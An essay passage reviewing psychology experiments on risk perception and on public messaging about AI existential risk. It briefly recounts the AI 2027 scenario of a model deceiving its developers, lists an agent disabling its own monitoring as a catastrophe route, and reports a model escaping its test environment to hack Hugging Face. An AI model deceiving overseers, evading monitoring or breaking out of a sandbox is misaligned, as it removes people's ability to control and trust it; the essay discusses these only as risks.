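Making people more worried corrects their judgment only if they were not worried enough. Bates's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes a 2021 experiment in which Alyssa Sinclair and colleagues tried to correct errors in both directions among 735 Americans during the COVID-19 pandemic. A quarter of the participants imagined hosting a dinner for friends and relatives, whom they named. In the scenario, someone coughed at the table and tested positive three days later, so the host had to call all the guests. Another quarter imagined the same thing happening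 to a stranger, another read about rabbits that fell ill from bad produce, and the rest had no such task.

Everyone then guessed the chance that a group of local people would include someone with the virus, for groups of 5 to 500. This chance rises quickly with the size of the group. If 1 percent of local people have the virus, and guests are a random selection of them, it is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

for a group of n people, or about 5 percent for 5 people, 40 percent for 50 and 99 percent for 500. The researchers used current county figures to tell participants whether they had guessed too high or too low.

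After this feedback, people who had underestimated the risk became warier of most of the 15 everyday activities, such as eating in a restaurant, and people who had overestimated it became less wary. One to three weeks later, the change had lasted best among those who had imagined people they knew. The county figures showed people whether to be more or less wary, and imagining the dinner seems to have helped them remember. Imagining alone had a more limited effect. *Imagining a personalized scenario selectively increases perceived risk of viral transmission*, a companion paper by Sinclair, Stanley and colleagues (2021), found that the personal scenario raised perceived risk selectively in older adults.

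A hospital that has measured how often its dosing program makes a harmful recommendation could copy this method. An imagination exercise about an AI catastrophe might also make people more worried, but the organisers would have no figure for judging whether people were worried enough.

### Learning a risk from a description or from experience

The farmers had learned about loaders mostly by driving them, while a new employee might learn about them from the leaflet. People make different choices depending on whether they learned the odds from experience or from a description.

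Suppose one option pays £1 for certain, and another has a 10 percent chance of paying £10 and otherwise pays nothing. Both pay £1 on average. Most people who read a description of these odds choose the gamble, according to *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*. When people have to learn the odds by trying the options repeatedly, most prefer the certain £1. They act as if the rare prize were more likely than it is when they read about it, and less likely when they learn from experience. Similarly, most people avoid an option described as having a small chance of a large loss.

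Ralph Hertwig and colleagues, whose 2004 work helped establish this gap, attributed it to small samples and to the extra weight people give to recent outcomes, as did Greg Barron and Ido Erev. Small samples often contain no rare events. If 1,000 people each use a machine 20 times, and it has a 1 percent chance of failing badly on each use, about 820 of them will never see a failure (0.99²⁰ is about 82 percent). If they go only by experience, they will put the risk at zero. The other 180 will have seen at least one failure in 20 uses and will put the risk at 5 percent or more. The average of all 1,000 estimates would be about right, but most people would underestimate the danger. The extra weight on recent outcomes lowers estimates further, because even someone who has seen a failure has usually had several uses without one since.

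So people can neglect a rare event without reasoning badly about probabilities. *Experience and rationality under risk* quotes Hertwig and Erev as saying that the gap doesn't require anyone to underweight a probability in the formal sense. Someone who has never seen the machine fail may just have a wrong estimate of how often it fails.

The gap is moderately large. According to *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, the share of people choosing an option differs by an average of 13.3 percentage points when the rare outcome has a probability of 5 percent or less. In experiments where people can sample the options before they choose, the gap across all probabilities averages 18.7 points when one option is risky and the other is safe, and 7 points when both are risky.

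*Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience* gives vaccination as an everyday example. Parents who read about a vaccine's rare side effect may give it too much weight, while doctors who have vaccinated many children without trouble may give it too little.

Elke Weber applied the idea to climate change in 2006, arguing that it fails to frighten people partly because they know it mainly from statistics. Bø and Wolff point out that climate change happens too slowly for anyone to perceive directly, so people use extreme weather as a stand-in.

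People can learn about the risks of advanced AI from both stated probabilities and their own experience. An office worker may read that some researchers see a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, then go back to a chatbot that has never caused serious trouble. The gambling experiments don't show which will count for more, since most give people only one of the two kinds of information, but the worker will use the chatbot more often than they read the number. Even a thousand harmless conversations with today's chatbot would provide little information about how a more capable system would behave with access to the company's bank account.

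### Growth that looks like a straight line

Experience is an especially poor guide to something that grows by a constant multiple. Suppose the longest task an AI system can complete takes a skilled person one hour, and that this length doubles every six months. After a year it is four hours, a gain of three hours. Someone who expects the same gain every year will be close at first and then badly wrong.

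| Years from now | Doubling every six months | Adding three hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 2 | 16 hours | 7 hours |
| 3 | 64 hours | 10 hours |
| 4 | 256 hours | 13 hours |
| 5 | 1,024 hours | 16 hours |

Five years contain ten doublings, so the true figure grows 1,024-fold (2¹⁰), to about half a year of full-time work. The straight-line forecast grows 16-fold, to two days.

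Exponential growth bias is the tendency to judge exponential growth as if it were linear. Researchers have documented it since the 1970s, including among people with an advanced education in mathematics, according to *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*.

In an experiment reported in *Intuition and exponential growth*, people estimated how many cases of an infectious disease there would be if cases grew by 26 percent a day. The correct answer was 999,253 and the median answer was 15,000. Other participants learned that cases doubled every three days, which is nearly the same rate, and their median answer was 256,000. The share who showed a bias toward underestimating growth fell from 90 to 67 percent. People were worst at judging the benefit of slower growth. Cutting the daily rate from 26 to 9 percent would have prevented 986,330 cases, but the median estimate was 8,600.

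Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, showed that people can overcome the bias with help. They ran three online experiments in the United States in mid-March 2020. In the first, participants saw the growth in infections as largely linear. In the other two, some participants got help that broke the calculation into smaller steps, so they could work out the number of infections in stages instead of guessing the total (*Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*). These participants made smaller errors than the control group and supported social distancing more.

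This worked better than the warning Lichtenstein and colleagues gave about causes of death, perhaps because participants had to do a calculation instead of only watching for a bias. However, the study measured support for distancing, not whether participants stayed at home.

A forecast can be wrong even when its arithmetic is correct. An epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect, and progress in AI could slow if developers ran short of chips, electricity or ideas. Someone who predicts 16-fold growth because they expect a shortage of chips may turn out to be right, but someone who predicts it because last year's gain was three hours has not considered whether progress will slow.

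### Believable stories and long lists

Most of the errors described so far make an unfamiliar danger seem too unlikely, but a detailed story can make one particular future seem too likely.

The best-known demonstration is an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, which Schneier recounts. Participants read about Linda, who was 31, outspoken and very bright, had majored in philosophy and had taken part in antinuclear demonstrations. When they ranked statements about her by probability, 89 percent put "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". The first statement cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people judge by resemblance, and the extra detail makes the description fit Linda better even though it can only lower the probability.

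Hertwig objected that the word "and" is ambiguous, so participants might have been answering a different question. Cheng, Fong and colleagues tested this with 1,032 people by comparing two wordings of the combined statement. Their results for the Linda problem supported the original account.

In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about advanced AI. It describes, often month by month, how a fictional American company automates its own AI research, China steals one of its models, and staff find signs that a later model is deceiving them. In one of the story's two endings, the company races ahead and its AI eventually kills almost everybody. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

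Suppose, purely for illustration, that a story like this depends on five independent steps and that a reader gives each a 70 percent chance. The chance of all five is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

or about one in six. The reader agreed with every step and may well finish the story thinking it probable. Each added event gives the next one a cause, which makes the story more convincing, but also gives it another chance to be wrong.

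Critics of AI scenarios can misuse this calculation too. The steps in *AI 2027* are not independent, since a company whose models speed up research is a more attractive target for spies. If the first step has a 70 percent chance and each of the four later ones has a 90 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has a 46 percent chance. The ending is also more likely than the whole story, because the theft could fail and the company could still build an AI that it can't control. Finding the theft far-fetched is therefore hardly any reason to doubt the catastrophe.

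To estimate the chance of the ending, a reader has to add up the chances of the other routes to it, and the way someone presents those routes affects the estimate. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed in 1994 that people generally judge an event more likely when they consider the separate ways it could happen. They called this unpacking. For example, people tend to think death from "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" is more likely than death from "a natural cause", although both phrases cover the same deaths.

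A list of ways that AI could cause a catastrophe (a stolen model, an engineered virus, an agent that disables its own monitoring) would probably raise readers' estimates of the likelihood for the same reason. The list may make readers overestimate the danger by drawing attention to remote possibilities, or it may correct an underestimate by reminding them of real ones they had forgotten. The increase alone doesn't show which has happened.

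Adding a probability to each route can have the opposite effect. Across seven main experiments and six supplementary ones, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) found that people judged an outcome less likely after learning the probabilities of the routes to it. No single route can be more likely than the outcome itself, and the small numbers seem to lower people's overall estimate. A report that gave six independent routes to an AI catastrophe a 3 percent chance each could therefore reassure its readers, although the chance of at least one of them happening would be about 17 percent.

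## Experiments on how people weigh human extinction

Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 5 percent still has to decide how much that risk matters compared with hospitals, schools and everything else a government could pay for. The number of people who would die should affect the answer, but people's concern often hardly rises with the number of victims. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity.

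In the standard demonstration, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked visitors to two shopping malls what their households would pay for wire nets to stop migrating birds from dying in waste-oil ponds (*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, 1992). One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. Exxon paid for the research after the Exxon Valdez oil spill. It expected the authorities to use a similar survey to price the damage, so it stood to gain if such surveys looked unreliable. One of the researchers later wrote that Exxon had not pressured the team.

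People show a milder version of the same pattern when valuing human lives. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, asked 25 UK residents to imagine being a minister who could spend up to £100,000 on each of several flood projects. For projects in the UK, they gave an average of £13,175 to save one person, £2,972 per person to save five, and £7.04 per person to save 10,812. The total rose about sixfold while the number of lives rose almost 11,000-fold. The spending limit explains much of this, since £100,000 divided among 10,812 people is £9.25 each. But the amount per life fell by three quarters between one person and five, where hardly anyone spent the full sum. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* summarises the usual explanation, which is that people rely on their feelings,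 and these respond much more to images and stories than to numbers.

### Losing everyone and losing almost everyone

Extinction would also mean the loss of everyone who might have lived later. The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a thought experiment to separate that loss from the deaths themselves. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted it in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a series of studies with 2,507 people. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 percent. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was bigger between the first two outcomes or the last two.

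In a world of 8 billion people, the first gap is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is 1.6 billion. Anyone who counts only deaths should find the first gap four times as large as the second. But if 20 percent of humanity survives, the survivors could recover and have descendants for a very long time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that humanity could have 10¹⁶ or more future lives, and anyone who counts those lives should find the second gap millions of times larger than the first. Parfit thought the second gap was larger but expected most people to disagree.

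In the British sample, only 23 percent chose the second gap, an answer that Schubert and colleagues describe as finding extinction "uniquely bad". Other participants read altered versions of the question, and the table shows the percentage in each group who chose the second gap.

| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
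|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Catastrophe makes people sterile | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Kills people, with a reminder about the long term | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Kills people, but any survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

Schubert and colleagues predicted that people would feel less for zebras, or for people who can't have children, than for people who die, and so would think more about the loss of the species in the first two cases. The results mostly matched this prediction, although the effect of sterility in the American sample could be due to chance.

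Reminding people to consider long-term consequences roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people neglect the future unless something draws their attention to it. But they also told these participants that humanity could recover from losing 80 percent of its people, which the original question didn't mention. Someone who assumed that civilisation would never recover had good reason to think that the loss itself would do most of the damage. The reminder may therefore have changed people's beliefs about recovery as well as drawing their attention to the future.

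The researchers recruited the people in the last column mainly through the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Their answers show that the question detects a real difference between people. But only 28 of them answered the basic version, and their answers can't show whether they joined the movement because they believed extinction is uniquely bad or came to believe it there.

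### How likely is likely enough

People who see extinction as a very large disaster, rather than a different kind of disaster, might still put preventing it first if they thought it likely enough. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues ran five studies between 2022 and 2024 to find out how likely people would have to think extinction was before they made preventing it their top priority (*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, 2026).

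In the first study, 185 Americans gave a median estimate of a 5 percent chance of human extinction within 100 years. They were also asked how high the chance would have to be for prevention to become "the very highest priority" of governments and society, and their median answer was 30 percent. Another study put the same questions to 143 people in China, whose median answers were 15 and 40 percent. Coleman and colleagues had expected lower estimates in China, but the difference between the countries was small enough to be due to chance. In both countries, most people set a threshold above their own estimate, which implies that they didn't think extinction was likely enough to make preventing it the top priority.

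Some of the Americans' answers contradict each other, however. In the same survey, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority. Since 71 percent had set a threshold above their estimate, at least a third of the sample must have held both that preventing extinction should come first and that extinction wasn't likely enough for that. The statement named only one cause, so people could agree with it without ranking that cause against others.

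For a later study, 251 Americans ranked eight issues in March 2024. Extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes. The ranks people gave extinction varied more than they would have if everyone had placed it at random, so many people must have put it near the top and many others near the bottom.

Coleman and colleagues had already tried to change people's minds in two experiments in early 2023. In January, they asked half of a sample of 1,000 Americans how likely a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million would have to be to become the top priority, before asking the same question about extinction. They hoped that this would make the much larger stakes of extinction obvious, and it lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20 to 9.5 percent. Everyone then chose between preventing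 extinction and five ordinary issues, on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the ordinary issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction). The average was 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

In the March experiment, 568 Americans either went straight to the questions or first spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to calculate expected value. The training taught people to estimate an event's probability and the size of its consequences, then multiply the two. One example was a volcano that was unlikely to erupt but would kill so many people if it did that preparing for it was worthwhile. Of those who took the training, 85 percent got at least two of three practice problems right. The researchers then told them to apply the method to extinction.

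| | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the chance of extinction | 12% | 5% |
| Median threshold for top priority | 22% | 20% |
| Average priority (−3 to +3) | −0.68 | −0.69 |
| Share whose threshold exceeded their estimate | 61% | 77% |

The training did not change people's priorities, and it made them think extinction less likely. Coleman and colleagues had predicted the opposite of the result in the last row. They suggest that people may not have known how to apply the lesson to extinction, may already have been reasoning roughly this way, or may have fairly fixed priorities. The drop in estimates is harder to explain, but working through examples of unlikely disasters may have reminded people how small a probability can be.

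Fixed priorities are a doubtful explanation, because the average score was above zero in the city experiment and well below zero in the training experiment two months later, even though the scale and the five ordinary issues were the same. One difference is that only people in the city experiment had just read about a risk that would kill everyone in the world if it happened. The samples may also have differed in other ways, but the gap of 1.2 points is about twelve times the effect of the city question. People's priorities may shift with the wording of a survey even if they aren't based on arithmetic.

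### Expected value and its critics

Coleman and colleagues used expected value as a benchmark for how people ought to set priorities, without assuming that people reason this way. The expected value of an action is

(probability of outcome 1 × its value) + (probability of outcome 2 × its value) + ...

and the rule is to choose the action with the highest total. In their example, a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives is worth 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 lives, so it beats saving one life for certain.

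In a world of 8 billion people, a programme that cut the chance of human extinction this century from 5 to 4.9 percent would save 0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million lives in expectation, even if future generations count for nothing, and few health programmes could save as many.

The calculation also depends on how far the programme lowers the risk, which the question about thresholds didn't specify. Spending public money on a 30 percent risk is wasteful if nobody can reduce it, while spending on a 1 percent risk is well worth it if a cheap programme could halve it. No particular threshold is therefore correct on expected-value grounds, and a person who answers "30 percent" isn't necessarily mistaken. Although 92 percent of the Americans in the first study thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, they may have doubted that anyone knew how to do it efficiently.

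There are also reasons to reject the benchmark itself. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, a project that lowered the risk by one part in a trillion would be worth 10,000 lives, yet nobody could distinguish it from a useless one. Probabilities that aren't tiny may also be too unreliable to use in the calculation. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues this about AI because there is no good class of similar past events from which to estimate how likely extinction is. This is a reason to distrust an estimate of 5 percent, but someone who sincerely believes that estimate has less reason to reject the benchmark, since 5 percent is not a tiny probability.

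A government may also owe more to today's patients than to people who might never exist. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine such preferences closely. This objection weakens the argument from future generations, but an extinction this century would kill today's patients too.

The deepest disagreement is about what makes extinction bad. On some moral views, bringing a happy person into existence benefits nobody, because nobody would have missed out if that person had never existed. On these views, extinction is about as bad as the deaths and suffering it involves, and the majority in the basic version of Schubert's experiment was right rather than short-sighted. Schubert and colleagues asked Americans whether an extra happy person makes the world better, and the average answer was close to the midpoint of the scale.

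Rejecting expected value can make preventing extinction a higher priority, because under some precautionary principles, avoiding a catastrophe takes precedence over any number of ordinary benefits.

### Dividing money among several risks

People who agree that preventing extinction comes first still have to choose which danger to work on. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, gave Americans a hypothetical $100 million to divide among three independent risks and asked them to make it as likely as possible that humanity would survive all three. Since a single catastrophe is enough to end humanity, the chance of surviving is a product:

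(s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × (s₃ + a₃v₃)

Here s is the chance of surviving a risk if nobody spends anything on it, v is the money spent on it, and a is how much each unit of money helps.

Multiplying leads to some surprising choices. Suppose humanity has a 4 percent chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40 percent chance of surviving another. One project would raise the 4 percent to 9, and a second would raise the 40 percent to 80. The second looks far better, but the chance of surviving both catastrophes is

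- 9% × 40% = 3.6% with the first project
- 4% × 80% = 3.2% with the second.

The chance is 1.6 percent without either project, so the first project multiplies it by 2.25 and the second doubles it. Other things being equal, the money should go to the risk that humanity is least likely to survive.

In their first experiment, Elga and colleagues analysed answers from 783 people, who gave more of the budget to risks that were easier to reduce with money. But they spread the budget too evenly and gave too little to the risks with the lowest chance of survival. In a second experiment, the researchers described the projects in terms of survival instead of disaster, and told some participants how many times each project could multiply the chance of survival. Neither change helped. In the group that saw the multipliers, 59 percent failed a check on whether they were following the task, compared with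 about a third of the others.

This error matters less when humanity is likely to survive. If humanity has a 95 percent chance of surviving one risk and a 99 percent chance of surviving another, adding half a percentage point to the first gives an overall chance of 94.545 percent, and adding it to the second gives 94.525 percent. The difference is only 0.02 percentage points, so a person who thinks extinction is unlikely can fund whatever removes the most risk per dollar. Spreading money evenly is also more sensible in practice than in the experiment, where the last dollar spent on a risk helped as much as the first.

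Elga and colleagues recommend showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with how much it would reduce the total risk, so that nobody has to multiply in their head. They have not tested whether this works.

### Whether a higher probability would raise the priority

Coleman and colleagues did not try to raise anyone's estimate of the risk. The training comes closest to testing whether estimates affect priorities. It more than halved the median estimate but did not change priorities, which should have fallen if they followed estimates. However, the training also taught people to take unlikely disasters seriously, which could have offset any fall.

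So a campaign that persuades the public to put the risk from AI at 10 percent instead of 5 may not make AI a higher priority for anyone. One result seems to suggest otherwise. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard in which Soares argued that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and the share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent. But these people had chosen to attend, and the talk may have raised both answers without one causing the other. The survey also didn't ask what they would give up to reduce the risk. In Coleman's surveys, too, people rated extinction as a high priority until they had to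 rank it against healthcare.

The probabilities people give for extinction may mean little. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates from the United States and elsewhere, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5 percent. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and completed the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director says that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. If the way a question is asked can change the answer this much, many respondents probably had no definite probability in mind, and their priorities could hardly have depended on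 one.

Most of the participants in these experiments came from online panels of people paid to answer surveys, and in China Coleman and colleagues excluded 59 of 202 people for failing an attention check. None of the participants in these experiments controlled a budget. A more direct test would give randomly chosen officials different expert estimates of the risk from AI, then have them divide real money between reducing that risk and something they already fund.

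## Experiments with messages about AI risk

Most trials of messages about AI risk measure immediate concern, and provide much less evidence about lasting belief, support for policies or action. A person who reads an alarming article about AI may raise their estimate of the chance of extinction, but still oppose every proposed law and never contact a politician.

### Changing an estimate

The Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group, ran some of the earliest trials. Its *Paper Summary* covers ten surveys of 50 American or Dutch adults each. Participants answered the same questions before and after seeing one article or video about the danger from AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. In a follow-up with 350 Americans in April 2023, the Observatory found that average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points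 on a 0-to-10 scale, depending on the article or video.

Neither round included a control group that read about something else. Some participants may have raised their answers because they guessed the survey's purpose, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate that from persuasion.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose much of its power, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again. One of the eleven was a dummy. The researchers introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

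In the main poll of 500 people, 65 percent kept the same estimate, 20 percent raised it and 15 percent lowered it. The real arguments raised the average by about 1.3 percentage points. Participants rated the argument about music the third most compelling of the eleven, although it was the third worst at raising estimates. Either many of them weren't reading closely, or they took "compelling" to mean little more than "well put".

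In AI Impacts' first poll, each argument came with counterarguments. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate of AI risk, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later polls, estimates rose overall. The groups were small and answered in different rounds, so the size of the reversal is uncertain.

The way people gave their answers also mattered. Some typed a number, some moved a slider, and others pressed a button for a range such as 5 to 25 percent. People who used buttons gave substantially lower estimates before reading anything, perhaps because two of the buttons covered answers below 5 percent, which made such low answers seem normal. People who used sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. Some changes that look like persuasion in a slider survey therefore come from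 imprecise answers.

The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. One reader of the results pointed out that the argument gave 5 percent as an example of what experts believe. The median participant had started at 11 percent, so moving towards the experts' figure would have meant lowering their estimate.

Articles may change people's general opinion of AI more easily than their specific beliefs about it. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans three articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms. Afterwards, they had a much lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, but it was unclear whether they worried more about humans losing control of AI. The researchers asked different questions about testing and control before and after the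 reading, which makes changes on those topics harder to interpret.

### The Harvard audience

The average estimate rose by about 6 points after the Harvard event in March 2026. Kestin and Soares offered seven ranges as answers and counted each one as its midpoint. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range after the event, 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one. The median, which is the middle person's answer, rose from 50 to 70 percent. That makes the effect seem much larger, but the median moved up by only one range, from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent.

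Self-selection limits how far this result generalizes. The participants chose to attend an evening talk by the co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so they may have been unusually open to its argument. Before the talk, 57 percent of them put the risk at 40 percent or higher. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent, although that question didn't tell them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 40 of those who answered the first survey did not complete the second, so anyone who left unimpressed is missing from the results.

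The same people gave different answers an hour later, which self-selection can't explain. Social pressure might explain some of the change, since they had just been in a room with the speaker, who also co-wrote the analysis. The largest changes came from the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

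### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Critics often argue that warnings about extinction from AI distract from harms it already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran all three in the United States, in February, May and June 2024, and ran the May experiment in Britain as well. Participants saw five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group saw none.

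The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June, on a scale from 1 to 5. If the headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings compared with the control group's.

| Rating of present harms | Trial | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
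|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI can cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI can cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likely within ten years | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likely within ten years | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occur | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

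A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and the adjustment accounts for the many comparisons the researchers made. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which did not reappear in the larger June trial. Most of the other differences could easily be due to chance, but they tend to be in the opposite direction.

Hoes and Gilardi's findings are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people much less worried about present harms. But legislatures have limited time and research funders have fixed budgets, so extinction warnings could still draw resources away from present harms even if people rate every danger as serious. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review article, similarly points out that the result leaves open whether the warnings affect funding and regulators'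 attention. Critics who are mainly worried about institutions could accept all of these findings without changing their minds.

### One victim or a statistic

People tend to feel more for one person whose story they know than for a larger group described in numbers, and to be more willing to help that person. Psychologists call this the identifiable-victim effect. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* (Ward et al., 2024) tested whether it also applies to concern about AI. The researchers wrote short stories about dangers such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had one version about a single victim and another that gave statistics on the scale of the problem. They showed each of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia one story, and measured their concern about AI risks before and after.

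Concern rose after both versions, but it ended 0.06 points higher among people who read about a single victim than among those who read the statistics. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.016) but tiny. It is equivalent to one reader in 17 choosing an answer one point higher than they would have after the statistics, with the other 16 answering the same. With almost 1,800 participants, the study could detect a difference too small for a campaign to notice.

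Ward and colleagues reported that readers found the single-victim stories more vivid, although one figure caption has this reversed, apparently by mistake. In their analysis, vividness accounted for about two thirds of the difference in concern. But they did not vary vividness separately, so people who were already more worried may have rated their story as more vivid.

### Jobs, children and extinction

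*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find those most likely to make people act, for example by signing a petition. The study was done for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public over AI. It tested three messages on each of six themes. Every respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

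Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last overall. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

Forcing people to choose prevents them from calling everything important, but the resulting scores are only relative, so they can't show whether all 18 messages would send people to a protest or none would. Three messages are also a small sample for a theme. A single message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real lowered the mental health theme's score. People picked the other two mental health messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst.

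Jobs may also be a weaker basis for a campaign than the score suggests. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected a threat to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues openly advocate mobilising the public. They argue that AI companies will otherwise get the policies they want, and they looked for the messages most likely to prevent that. Their advocacy doesn't make their ranking of the messages wrong, but they say the results show what mobilises people without having measured whether anyone took action.

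### Reminders of death

Trippenbach and colleagues partly use terror management theory to explain why extinction messages fail. According to this theory, people control their fear of death by holding on to their self-esteem and their culture's view of the world, and a reminder of death makes them defend both more strongly. A slogan saying that everyone will die should therefore lead people to dismiss it.

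In a 1994 experiment, Jeff Greenberg and colleagues had American students write about their own death. These students then preferred the writer of a pro-American essay over the writer of an anti-American one more strongly than other students did. Many Labs 4, a replication project that Richard Klein and colleagues published in 2022, repeated the experiment with 1,550 people at 17 laboratories. Some laboratories followed advice from the original researchers and others designed their own version, but the effect did not appear in either group. The theory behind the experiment rests on many other studies, so one failed replication doesn't refute it, but the failure is a good reason not to base a campaign on the theory.

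Even if the effect is real, it needn't make people reject warnings about AI. The theory predicts that people will defend the beliefs they already hold, and someone who already distrusts technology companies could defend that view by welcoming the warning.

The trials of AI messages don't fit the claim well either. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, headlines about extinction raised participants' ratings of catastrophic risk, and the Existential Risk Observatory's articles and videos raised estimates of the likelihood of extinction. In the Seismic test, messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about inequality, even though such weapons also remind people of death. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves say that news reports of teenagers' suicides account for some of the public's interest in the dangers to children.

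However, survey participants are paid to read the messages. Outside a survey, people who dislike thinking about death may never click on an article about AI risk, and these trials would not detect that. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the theory applies to AI messages.

A simpler explanation is that many people find extinction by AI far-fetched. In July and August 2026, the messaging firm Engagious held focus groups in which conservatives and liberals reacted to a script as they heard it. The July script cited warnings from AI executives, which persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. The August script described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative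 and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that catastrophic risks then no longer seemed implausible to them. A fear of death would not explain why a true story made the same danger easier to accept. But the firm gave no sample sizes and changed other parts of the script at the same time, so a proper experiment is needed to test whether the story caused the shift.

### From concern to policy and action

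The July groups also supported six proposed measures, including government testing of AI systems and an emergency off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If Engagious is right, a campaign for such rules may not need to persuade anyone that extinction is likely.

An experiment on other topics shows how far concern and policy support can diverge. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people write a story about their own life after some event, with an AI model suggesting the next few words. In one trial of 1,007 Americans, those who used the system this way wrote about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to science funding. In another trial, of 894 people, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. In each trial, one comparison group read an expert's story on a similar subject, and another used the system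 to write about something unrelated.

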